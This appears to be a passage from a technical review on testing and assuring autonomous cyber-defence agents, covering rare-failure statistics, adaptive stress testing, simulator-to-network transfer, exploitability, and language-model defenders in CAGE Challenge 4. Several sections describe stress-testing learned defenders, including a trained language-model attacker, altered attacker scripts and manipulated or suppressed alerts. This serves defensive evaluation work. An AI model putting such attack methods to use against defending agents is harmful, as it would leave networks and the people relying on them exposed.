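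A second indicator can greatly reduce the number of wrong isolations. Suppose the agent isolates a machine only if a separate check on its outgoing traffic also looks suspicious, and this check flags 90% of compromised machines and 1% of healthy ones. If the two indicators err independently, the 1,000 wrong isolations fall to 10, while the right ones fall from 9.9 to 8.9. Nearly half of all isolations are then correct. However, the agent misses about one more compromise in ten, and the second check delays each isolation.

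That result depends heavily on the two detectors raising false alarms independently. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, for example because a nightly backup triggers both indicators, about 500 wrong isolations remain and fewer than 2% of isolations are correct. Programs that look independent often fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two detectors trained on the same logs may well share failures in the same way.

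Other evidence can raise the base rate. If analysts have confirmed an intruder in a subnet where one machine in a hundred is probably compromised, the original alarm alone gives a 91% chance that the flagged machine is compromised. An isolation rule that is reckless in normal operation may therefore be sensible during a confirmed intrusion. For the same reason, if an attacker is active in most test episodes, an agent's isolations can look far more accurate than they will be in deployment.

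### Importance sampling

Testers can save effort by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester draws each test condition $x_i$ from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the natural one, $p$, and estimates the failure probability as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

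where $C_i$ is 1 if the agent fails in episode $i$ and 0 if it does not. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight. A failure under a condition that the tester has made 500 times more common counts for one five-hundredth of a failure.

For example, suppose one episode in 1,000 naturally falls during a full restoration from backup. In 10% of these episodes, and never otherwise, the agent mistakes the traffic for data theft and isolates the payroll server. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would probably include no failures. If the tester instead sets half of the 1,000 episodes during restorations, about 50 will end in failure, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need more than 500,000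 episodes for the same precision.

Unlike the pure search methods, this method can give a failure rate with a margin of error, but it depends on the tester having some idea of where the failures are. Suppose the agent also fails whenever a shared security certificate expires, which happens in one episode in 5,000 and brings the true failure rate to 3 in 10,000. If the altered distribution includes an expiry only once in 100,000 episodes, about 99 test campaigns in 100 will miss it and give a rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the other will give about 2 in 100. The average over many campaigns is correct, but a department runs only one. If the tester leaves out certificate expiry entirely, the average is wrong too.

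The natural frequencies also have to be right. If restorations really occur in one episode in 200, the estimate in the first example is five times too low, and running more episodes will not reveal the error.

### Adaptive stress testing

When nobody knows which conditions are dangerous, a second learning program can look for them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed this approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) using ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing. The method treats the search for a failure as a game played by a reinforcement learning program, with the tested system as part of the game's environment.

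At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, which is anything in the environment that chance would normally decide. For an aircraft this might be a pilot's manoeuvre, and for a network it might be a late alert or an administrator logging in at midnight. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the tested system respond, and returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out. The search program then receives its reward and tries again. Over one run, the total reward is in essence

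$$G = \sum_{t}\ln p(x_t\mid s_t) \;-\; d$$

Here $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $d$ measures how far the run ended from a failure, with $d = 0$ if it reached one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure has the highest total.

The likelihood term keeps the search from returning absurdly unlikely failures. Lee and colleagues observe that a failure is almost always possible, because an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Suppose the search finds two ways to make an agent isolate the payroll server. One needs five independent events with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and the other needs two with a probability of 1 in 100 each. Their natural log-probabilities sum to −11.5 and −9.2, so the search chooses the second, which is ten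 times more likely.

The distance term is easy to define for aircraft, where it can be the gap between two planes, but a network has no such natural measure. For a trained policy, it could be the probability the policy gave to the harmful action, so that a run in which the probability of isolating payroll rose from 1% to 30% counts as progress. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes an optional hint of this kind in the reward, to distinguish between runs that do not end in failure. The reward can also account for harm. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) weighs severity alongside likelihood, which suits a search for high-impact failures better than likelihood alone.

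A successful search gives engineers a specific sequence of events that they can replay to find and fix the fault. Engineers can also use the method to compare two versions of a system and find cases where only the new one fails, which would be useful after every retraining. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was replacing.

This kind of search generally cannot prove that no failure exists. When it does find a failure, it still does not give the overall failure rate, because the probability of one path to failure is only a minimum for the total. The "most likely" failure is also only the most likely one that the search found. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures and did so more efficiently. A department that used only the first algorithm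 would have been wrong about which failure was most likely.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A learned agent fails much more often earlier in its training, which leaves a useful record of failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 DeepMind paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, used this record to predict where the finished agent would fail. It tested the method on two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet.

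For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They used these records to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from a starting condition $x$. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, accepting each starting condition with a probability based on $f(x)$. If the predictions were perfect, the best acceptance probability would be the square root of $f(x)$.

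The finished humanoid agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The predictor considerably reduced the testing needed. The search figures below are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

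| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The method saves less testing when estimating the failure rate than when finding a single failure, because the sample has to cover every kind of failure. It also helped to choose between agents. After up to 500,000 episodes of random testing on 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The predictor-based estimates identified a version more than three times as reliable.

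This approach assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. That is plausible for a humanoid that loses its balance but less safe for a defence agent. Early in training, an agent may mostly miss attacks, whereas the finished agent's remaining failures may come from isolating healthy servers. A predictor trained on the early failures would then direct testers to the wrong episodes, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low. Running random tests as well gives some protection and requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

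The DeepMind team could check its estimates because it ran the finished humanoid agent for 20 million episodes to measure the true failure rate. Its method also relies on starting conditions that differ in difficulty. CAGE 2 episodes all start from the same position, so a predictor would have little basis for telling which episodes are harder unless testers varied the network layout, the users' activity and the attacker's plan.

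### Extrapolating from bad episodes

Extreme value methods estimate losses larger than any yet seen from the pattern of the largest ones observed. Hydrologists use them to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. The usual version sets a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve to the amounts by which losses exceed it:

$$P(L > u+y \mid L>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

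The scale $\sigma$ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape $\xi$ determines how slowly losses become rarer as they get larger. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Suppose 100 episodes out of 10,000 lose more than 50 units, and the best fit is $\sigma = 20$ and $\xi = 0.2$. The estimated chance of losing more than 300 units is then about 1 in 53,000 episodes, although no episode in the test came near that loss. But with only 100 large losses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.12, so values of 0 and 0.4 would also be reasonable. With $\sigma$ fixed, the estimated chance is 1 in 27 million for $\xi = 0$ and 1 in 8,800 for $\xi = 0.4$, which differ by a factor of about 3,000.

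The more serious problem is the assumption that very large losses continue the pattern of moderately large ones. This may hold if the loss is users' waiting time and the agent causes it by restoring too many machines, since a worse episode is then one with more restorations. It fails if the disaster has a separate cause, as with Policy B, whose one disaster could not be predicted from its ordinary episodes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software in general fails on specific combinations of events, not because some measurable stress grows too large. A simulator's reward also caps the loss in each step, so an extrapolated score may have little to do with the harm of a real outage.

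### Adding prior knowledge

A department usually knows more about an agent than its test results. It may have reviewed the design or used earlier agents from the same team. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only a small part of the prior, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with that part.

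Suppose an assessor is 70% sure, before any testing, that the agent fails in at most 1 episode in 100,000. The department's target is 1 in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with 70% probability and only just above 1 in 10,000 with the other 30%. Any other arrangement would make the clean tests more reassuring. After $n$ clean episodes, the guaranteed confidence that the agent meets the target is

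$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

with $\theta = 0.7$, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $p_0 = 0.0001$. To reach 95%, the department needs the following number of clean episodes.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Strong prior knowledge can cut the testing by more than two-thirds, while moderate knowledge reduces it little or not at all. The prior belief must be that the failure rate is below the target by some margin. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the agent meets the target of 1 in 10,000, no number of failure-free episodes raises the guaranteed confidence above 90%, because the true rate could still be just above the target, where tests can barely detect the difference.

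The method makes conservative assumptions only about what the assessor does not specify, so if the 90% is too optimistic, the result will be too. Littlewood and Strigini estimate how much confidence a good record justifies. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ previous uses, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight earlier agents, all shown to be good enough. At the time, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry avoided the issue by barring assessors from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence seemed.

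### Current practice in cyber defence

The applications of adaptive stress testing and learned failure prediction described here involve aircraft, cars and simulated robots. For cyber-defence agents, Hicks and colleagues say that evaluations typically report an average reward per episode with some measure of variation, and that proper analysis of that variation is often missing. In guidance based on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, they recommend several independent training runs, confidence intervals, and measures of what happens on the network as well as the reward. These are improvements, but the guidance includes no method for estimating the rate of a rare failure. Several training runs also show how much the training process varies, but a department will deploy a single policy and needs a bound on that policy's failure rate.

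QinetiQ, a British defence company, described in April 2025 how it evaluated agents for the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. It judged them by whether military users could still achieve four mission objectives, both under attack and with no attacker present. The runs without an attacker are directly relevant to the base-rate problem because the agent causes every disruption in them. The published account does not include the number of episodes run or a bound on the failure rate.

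A simulator provides much of what the search methods need, since testers can replay an episode and change one event at a time. The probability of each event is harder to obtain. A department can use its own logs to estimate how often backups fail, alerts arrive late or staff log in at night, but not how likely an attacker is to cause all three on the same night.

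## Whether test results hold on a real network against a real attacker

A cyber defence agent's good test results may not hold in service if the test network differs from the real one, or if an attacker learns how the agent behaves and changes tactics. Engineers can measure and reduce the differences between networks because those differences don't adapt to the agent, whereas an attacker looks for whatever the agent handles worst.

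### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator calculates what each action would do to an imaginary network, using rules that its programmers wrote. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, and real attack tools run against them. Actions in an emulator take as long as they would on real equipment, and they can fail for reasons no programmer anticipated. Training in an emulator is therefore slower. *AI vs. AI*, Miles's poster about Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, reports that training agents in a simulator and then transferring them was more than 1,000 times faster than training them in a real system.

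Simulators run this fast because they simplify things that matter to a defender. Some have no ordinary users and others have users who follow simple scripts, so the agent rarely sees unusual but harmless activity, such as a huge upload just before a deadline. Actions often take effect within a single step, whereas actions on a real network vary in length and overlap. Simple rules determine whether a command succeeds, so the agent may not face failures such as somebody having switched the machine off. Monitoring data arrives at every step, even though real sensors drop out. The simulated network also usually stays the same, while departments add and retire machines all the time.

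Simulators contain coding errors too. *CybORG++* (2024) lists faults in the original CAGE 2 simulator, including several defender actions that did not work as intended. For example, the simulator treated a decoy of one file-transfer service as a decoy of a web server, so an agent trained there learned the value of its decoys partly from an error.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, show how much a detail of this kind can move a score. They studied KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two learned defenders for CAGE Challenge 4 whose code and trained weights are public. In that simulator, some actions last several steps. If an agent receives a new command while an action is still running, the simulator discards the command without reporting an error. If the discarded command was a Restore, the simulator still deducts a point. The organisers' documented observation does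 not show whether an agent is busy, but both defenders' code reads this from the simulator and sends no new command while the agent is busy.

When the researchers switched that check off, KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points per episode from about −191, and H-MARL's fell by 145.98 from about −131. H-MARL executed the same actions at every step, so the network's defence was identical even though the score was more than twice as bad. Even with the check on, the penalty for Restores accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points that separate the two defenders, although the competition's published reward tables do not list it. A real response platform might queue the extra command, reject it or carry it out late, and the score does not measure how either agent would perform in those cases.

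The scores are also noisy. KEEP picks its actions at random from the probabilities its policy gives, and Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between its episodes to those picks and their consequences. Two identical copies of the policy, run on the same 100 scenarios, differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the competition's leaderboard. A department that bought the winner might therefore be acting on luck, even if test results did transfer to a real network.

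### Guidance from the 2025 workshop

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between a training environment and a real system into two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. Training on a live network with real users and attackers would eliminate it. The modelling gap would remain even then, because it comes from translating the network into the numerical observations, fixed set of actions, time steps and reward that reinforcement learning needs. For example, a perfect copy of a department's systems is of little use if the agent receives only one bit of information per machine.

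The table lists the hazards that the workshop's participants identified in each part, with their main recommendations. The first two rows cover virtualisation and the others cover modelling.

| Part of the environment | Common hazard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Network and machines | The agent learns to rely on quirks that exist only in the simulator | Check the simulator against emulated or real machines |
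| Users and attackers | Simple, predictable attackers produce brittle defenders | Use attackers that vary, switch strategy and learn; base users on real logs |
| Time | Strict turns, equal steps and clean resets, which real networks lack | Represent delays and overlapping actions; justify the length of an episode |
| Observations | The agent sees facts no monitoring tool could report, or less than an analyst would see | Build observations from the output of real detection tools |
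| Actions | Choices that match no real operation, or that are impossible at that moment | Map each action to a real operation and block invalid ones |
| Reward | A high score without a sound defence | Derive rewards from operational goals and keep them sparse |

The row on time deserves more attention because some attackers enter a network months or years before they do any damage, and an agent trained on fifty-minute episodes never encounters a slow intrusion from beginning to end. Longer episodes help only partly, because training discounts future losses. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss 1,000 steps ahead, or a little over eight hours at thirty seconds a step, counts for $0.99^{1000}$, or about one 23,000th, of the same loss now. Training therefore gives the agent almost no reward for preventing harm that will happen tomorrow. Hicks and colleagues suggest open-ended formulations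 for problems of this kind, and describe modelling time as an open challenge.

They advise starting with the smallest problem that keeps the essential decisions, getting that working, and then restoring the realism in stages. At each stage, the builders should compare the simulator with emulated or real machines and check whether the same action is possible in both, changes the network in the same way, produces the same observations, and earns the same reward.

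This advice is expert opinion, much of it from people who build such environments. Hicks and colleagues did not test whether agents trained this way transfer better. The advice to avoid observations that no real tool can supply is well founded, because they will certainly be missing after deployment. There is less support for the preference for sparse rewards, which rests on the experiments by Bates and colleagues, whose results in CAGE 2 were mixed.

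### Networks of other shapes and sizes

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. The CAGE 2 defender receives four numbers for each of thirteen machines, so a fourteenth machine would need four more inputs and its own set of actions, which the trained network lacks. A department would have to retrain and retest the agent whenever it added a server.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) removes this restriction with a graph neural network, which treats the computer network as a set of connected points. The model applies the same weights to every machine and its neighbours, however many there are, and condenses the result into a fixed-length summary. The agent then chooses from a short, fixed list of actions, and the software selects the machine to act on using intrusion alerts that a real defender would also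 have. Dudman and Bull tested these agents in CAGE 4, where several agents defend network segments that differ in size and layout. Their agents defended as well as conventionally trained ones and used their actions more efficiently. Deploying copies of one trained agent across the different segments improved both defence and efficiency.

The result answers an important practical objection, but only about network layout, because every segment in the test followed the same simulator's rules for alerts, timing and attackers.

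Two groups in the ARCD programme tested larger changes of layout. Miles describes how the company Trustworthy AI used GPT-4 to write 80 imaginary network configurations, averaging 24 computers each, because writing them by hand would have taken too long. Defenders trained on more of these networks did better on networks they had never seen. Another project reported early figures in January 2024. Its agents, trained on one nine-machine network, won 93.5% of episodes on a different nine-machine network, compared with 94.4% for agents trained on that network. On a fifty-machine network they won 88.4%. The win rate fell only slightly on the larger network, but the share of lost episodes rose from 6.5% to 11.6%, which matters more for assurance.

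Moving an agent to a different simulator is a harder test, because the rules change as well as the layout. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) ran this test on attacking agents, which learn by the same methods as defenders. They trained agents in a simulator called CyberWheel and ran them in another, NetSecGame, without retraining. The two simulators represent networks differently, so the researchers translated observations and actions between them. Some agents also had a learned component meant to turn observations from both simulators into similar inputs for the policy.

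| Version of the attacking agent | Wins in the home simulator | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and learned component | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Saika and colleagues point out that the learned component cut the difference between the agent's results in the two simulators by 70%. It did so only by lowering the agent's score in CyberWheel, its home simulator, from 99.1% to 60.5%, since the win rate in NetSecGame did not improve. For someone choosing an agent, the more useful lesson is that these very different CyberWheel scores went with nearly the same result in NetSecGame. In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, the agent won none of its episodes without the learned component and all twenty with it. The CyberWheel scores could not have predicted either outcome.

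### Trials on representative networks

The ARCD programme, which ran from March 2022 to March 2025, brought agents closer to real equipment than most academic work has. Its researchers tried several approaches, including training an agent in PrimAITE, a simulator, and then moving it to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues, citing a 2025 NATO paper by James Short, report that this transfer had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

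Another approach was to build the simulator and the emulator together. Miles describes CAESAR, an environment whose simulated actions correspond to commands in tools that real defenders and security testers use. This addresses the hazard, listed in the table, of actions that match no real operation. The same configuration file sets up both the simulation and the emulated network, which runs on rented cloud machines. The poster reports the team's first successful transfer of agents from simulation to emulation but gives no score for the transferred agents.

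A third project, VIRA, put a defensive agent on a physical test network of sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops, then attacked the network. The agent responded at machine speed and mostly blocked particular connections, which is less disruptive than isolating whole machines. The programme published the agent's responses at three stages of the attack and judged all three suitable. This is an encouraging demonstration, but even if the stages were independent trials, three successes out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

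The programme ended with a demonstration of autonomous defence in a representative military industrial control system. Frazer-Nash's announcement, *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), calls this a "world-first" but gives no measurements.

Together, the trials show that a trained agent can receive data from real tools, issue commands that work, and stop at least some attacks on real equipment. They do not include a success rate over repeated attacks outside a simulator. The networks were also small: as of August 2024, the largest that the programme's trained agents had successfully protected had about twenty machines, whereas a government department may have thousands.

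### Attackers that change tactics

Most published scores come from tests against attackers that follow a fixed script, and the hierarchical designs that do well in the CAGE challenges depend on this. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge chose between only two policies, one for the B-line attacker and one for the Meander attacker. It would have to use one of these even against an attacker that resembled neither.

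A modest change to the attacker's script can make a defender perform far worse. Rice and colleagues altered the standard CAGE 4 attacker so that it gained full control of machines faster, returned to machines it already held, and spent more of its time disrupting services. The new attacker does not learn and cannot see what the defender is doing. KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the original loss in both cases.

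In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan attacks on learned defenders in isolated simulators, rewarding it according to the results. On average, it increased the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628% compared with the standard attacker. In CyberWheel, it reduced the defender's reward by more than 99%. Masukawa and colleagues conclude that tests against fixed attackers badly underestimate how brittle these defenders are.

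The conclusion is right about the tests, but the size of the fall in score has more than one cause. A more destructive attacker lowers the score of any defender, including the best possible one. The altered script used by Rice and colleagues raised losses by about 500% without any learning. To find out how much of the loss comes from a weak defender rather than a stronger attacker, testers would also need to train a new defender against that attacker and measure how much of the loss it avoids.

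### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is a more exact way to describe the danger from an adaptive attacker. It is the amount an attacker gains by switching from its present tactics to those that work best against this particular defender:

$$E(\pi,\sigma) = \max_{a}\,U(\pi,a) - U(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender's policy, $\sigma$ is the attacker's current mix of strategies, and $U(\pi,a)$ is the attacker's average payoff when it uses strategy $a$. If the current mix earns the attacker 20 points and its best alternative would earn 55, exploitability is 35. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use a two-sided version, which takes the larger of the attacker's possible gain and the defender's. When that is zero, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

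BAE Systems, working in the ARCD programme, used this idea to train defenders as well as to grade them. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, build on a method known as double oracle, which repeats four steps:

1. Run every defender in a small collection against every attacker in another, and record the average payoffs in a table.
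2. Calculate the equilibrium of that table, which gives each side a mix of its policies.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mix, and a new defender against the attackers' mix.
4. Add each newcomer that beats the existing mix to its collection, and start again.

Palmer and colleagues extended the method so that several training techniques can each add new policies. The final defender is a weighted group of policies, and Miles reports its exploitability in two simulators.

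| Simulator | How the testers searched for a better attacker | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

In CAGE 2, the search found an attacker that earned 39.52 points more than the existing tactics. If the attacker's payoff equals the defender's loss, this advantage is worth about four extra steps of disruption at the operational server. After the defender trained against stronger attackers, the advantage fell by 132%, to −12.50 points. In PrimAITE it fell by 81% but stayed above zero, so an attacker could still find a small advantage. The two simulators use different scales, so the sizes of these advantages cannot be compared.

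True exploitability is never negative. An attacker can always keep its present tactics and gain nothing, so the maximum in the formula is at least as large as the payoff it already has. The figure of −12.50 arises because the testers did not know the best attacker and had to train one. Call the attacker they trained $\hat{a}$. What they measured was

$$\hat{E} = U(\pi,\hat{a}) - U(\pi,\sigma) \;\le\; E(\pi,\sigma)$$

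The newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the tactics already in use. This result is only a lower bound on the defender's exploitability, because an untried strategy might do better. For example, if the existing tactics earned 60 points, the new attacker earned 47.5, and an untried strategy would earn 90, the true exploitability would be 30, but the measured value would still be −12.5. A negative lower bound is less informative than zero, which is a lower bound known without any test.

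The result is still some evidence that the defender became harder to exploit, because the same kind of search had found a gain of 39.52 points against the earlier defender and now found neither that weakness nor any as large. However, a thorough search should at least have matched the existing tactics and returned a value of about zero. That it fell short suggests the new attacker had not finished learning, or that its training method suits this defender badly. The attackers' mix was also stronger by the end, which left less to gain by switching. A defender can have low exploitability and still lose heavily if the attacker's current tactics are already close to the best available.

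Training a better search can only partly solve this problem. The double oracle algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if each strategy it adds is an exact best response. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that finding one in a large cyber-defence game is intractable, and uses reinforcement learning to find approximate responses instead. Exact calculation is also infeasible in other large games, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2020) also trains a best response instead of calculating one exactly. Testers can run several different searches, give each a generous budget, and report the largest gain that any of them finds. This gain is a lower bound, which additional searches can raise but not reduce.

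A more accurate simulator gives a tighter bound on exploitability. If payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1 and the largest error in any entry of the estimated payoff table is $\tau$, an equilibrium of that table has a true exploitability of at most $2\tau$. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.05, an attacker choosing among the tested strategies can gain at most 0.10. Lanier and colleagues refine this known result by proving that an error matters only in proportion to how often the opponent's equilibrium mix uses the strategy concerned, so errors in match-ups that never arise do not matter.

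They apply this to errors from running the simulator too few times. The same algebra would cover errors from differences between the simulator and the real network, but more runs reduce only the sampling error and don't correct the simulator's rules. The bound also doesn't cover attacks missing from the table, and a real attacker has options that no simulator includes.

### Manipulated observations

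An attacker may also interfere with what the agent sees. Miles warns that a defending agent is itself a new target, and Hicks and colleagues add that inputs the agent does not need may give an attacker more to exploit. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs, which can cause errors that, as Timbers and colleagues put it, look like blunders to a person. Such an error could lead a defending agent to contain a healthy server or do nothing during an intrusion. Language-model agents are similarly vulnerable to hostile text.

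Common benchmarks hardly test defences against attackers that manipulate the defender's observations. FARLAND, an early environment for training network defenders, included such an attacker. The standard CAGE 4 attacker has nine types of action, covering discovery, intrusion, disruption and withdrawal, but none of them forges an alert. The heavy losses that Rice's and Masukawa's teams measured therefore came from attackers that did not manipulate the defender's observations.

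ARCD researchers tested their defenders with randomly missing alerts in a simulator of a ship's control systems. The defenders won more than 95% of the time when they received only 75% of the alerts. They could also learn successful policies when half of their own actions failed. These results are useful for understanding unreliable equipment, but they do not carry over to an adversary who chooses which alerts to suppress. If each alert has an independent 25% chance of going missing, and an intrusion produces five alerts, the defender misses all five in about one in 1,000 intrusions. An attacker able to suppress alerts would remove those five every time, even though the overall proportion of missing alerts might be far below 25%.

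A test for manipulated observations should therefore report the worst harm found for a given amount of interference, rather than the average over random faults. It should count wrongful containment as well as missed attacks.

### Better environments or live evidence

Specialists disagree about whether better environments can close the gap between test results and performance on a real network. Hicks and colleagues put most of their hope in them. They think an agent's usefulness depends on how faithfully its environment reflects the real problem, and they don't see the learning algorithms as the main obstacle. Their strongest argument is that many known faults are specific and can be fixed. Programmers can add delays, remove impossible observations and train attackers that learn. An environment is also the only place where an agent can safely make thousands of mistakes that would do harm on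 a real network.

One argument for the contrary view is that it is hard to know when a test environment is good enough. Saika and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of fidelity and that accurately replicating every target network would be prohibitively expensive. They compared transferred agents with agents native to an emulated network and found that they behaved very similarly, with a divergence of 0.085 on a measure where 0 means identical. But two agents can choose similar actions and still have different effects on the services around them. Validating a simulator properly requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes, so even the case for better environments depends on live evidence. Almost no such evidence exists at present, and Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

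The strength of live evidence depends on the kind of failure. In shadow mode, the agent's decisions are recorded but not carried out. The department with 2,700 machines would need little more than a year of this to gather enough healthy host-days for a tight bound on wrongful containment. No simulator could supply evidence as good, because nobody knows how to write down everything that real users do. But the same department sees only ten intrusions in a year. Even if the agent responded well to all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and shadow mode does not show whether the proposed actions would have worked.

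Those who favour live evidence therefore have a much stronger argument when the failure is wrongful containment. Most of the evidence on missed and mishandled attacks will have to come from emulated networks and trained attackers for as long as real intrusions remain rare. Live results on attacks also lose value over time, because intruders who meet the agent can learn from it. A department would have to repeat the search for stronger attackers periodically, even if it had not changed the agent or the network.

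## What changes when the agent is a language model

Because a language-model defender reads and writes text instead of numbers, it can fail in ways that a trained policy does not.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in charge of defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. At each step, software turns the agent's observation into a short written report covering the agent's last action and whether it worked, warnings from the other defenders, and suspicious events. The software sends the model this report with standing instructions that tell it to act as a cybersecurity expert, define each action and show examples of valid answers. The model replies with an action and a reason in a fixed format, and a small program reads the action and passes it to the simulator. If the program can't read the reply, the agent does nothing for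 that step.

To keep costs down, each request contained only the standing instructions and the current report, so the model had little information about the intrusion beyond its own last action. Agents for real operations usually keep a longer history and choose their own queries. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes one that handles a fault after a software release. It looks up recent changes, runs a few searches on logs and measurements, proposes a rollback, and submits any change for checking before it takes effect. The survey found fairly strong evidence that language models can read records and diagnose faults, but much less evidence that they can change configurations or act without supervision, which an autonomous defender has to do.

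The wording of the instructions shapes a language model's behaviour much as the reward shapes a trained agent's. Castro's team left the Remove action undefined, and the model took it to mean disconnecting a machine, although it actually ends malicious processes. The instructions did explain that Restore disrupts users, which is probably why the model avoided it. An engineer can use the penalties in a reward to work out how likely a compromise must be before a trained agent should act, but a written warning about disruption doesn't specify a threshold, so engineers can only learn the model's threshold by measuring it.

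### Scores against trained policies

Castro and colleagues compared a team of five language-model defenders with a team of five trained defenders based on KEEP, against several scripted attackers. Each experiment had two episodes of 500 steps. The times below exclude the time spent training KEEP.

| Defending team | Average score | Standard deviation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −493 | 95.9 | 45.2 seconds |
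| GPT-4o-mini | −2,547.2 | 498.8 | 4,704.6 seconds |

The language-model team scored worse than no defence at all against an attacker that focuses on disrupting critical services. The researchers attribute this partly to the reward, which penalises lost service but does not account for how much of the network the attacker controls. The criticism is fair, but lost service matters a great deal to a department that runs public services.

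The gap of more than 2,000 points is too large to be chance, even with a sample of only two episodes. Rice and colleagues put the standard error of KEEP's average at about 6.3 points over 100 episodes, which implies about 45 points over two. A better objection is that the comparison favoured KEEP, which had trained on this reward, while the language model was not told about it. The model's instructions also left out the Sleep action, so it presumably sent commands while its agent was still busy, and the simulator discards those.

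The choice of model and prompt mattered too. The team chose GPT-4o-mini, a small model, for its balance of speed and score, but the slower o3-mini did best when one language model worked alongside four trained defenders. In an earlier trial of prompts, GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with examples and an assigned role, though some of that difference may be chance. The team still used the prompt with examples and a role for every model.

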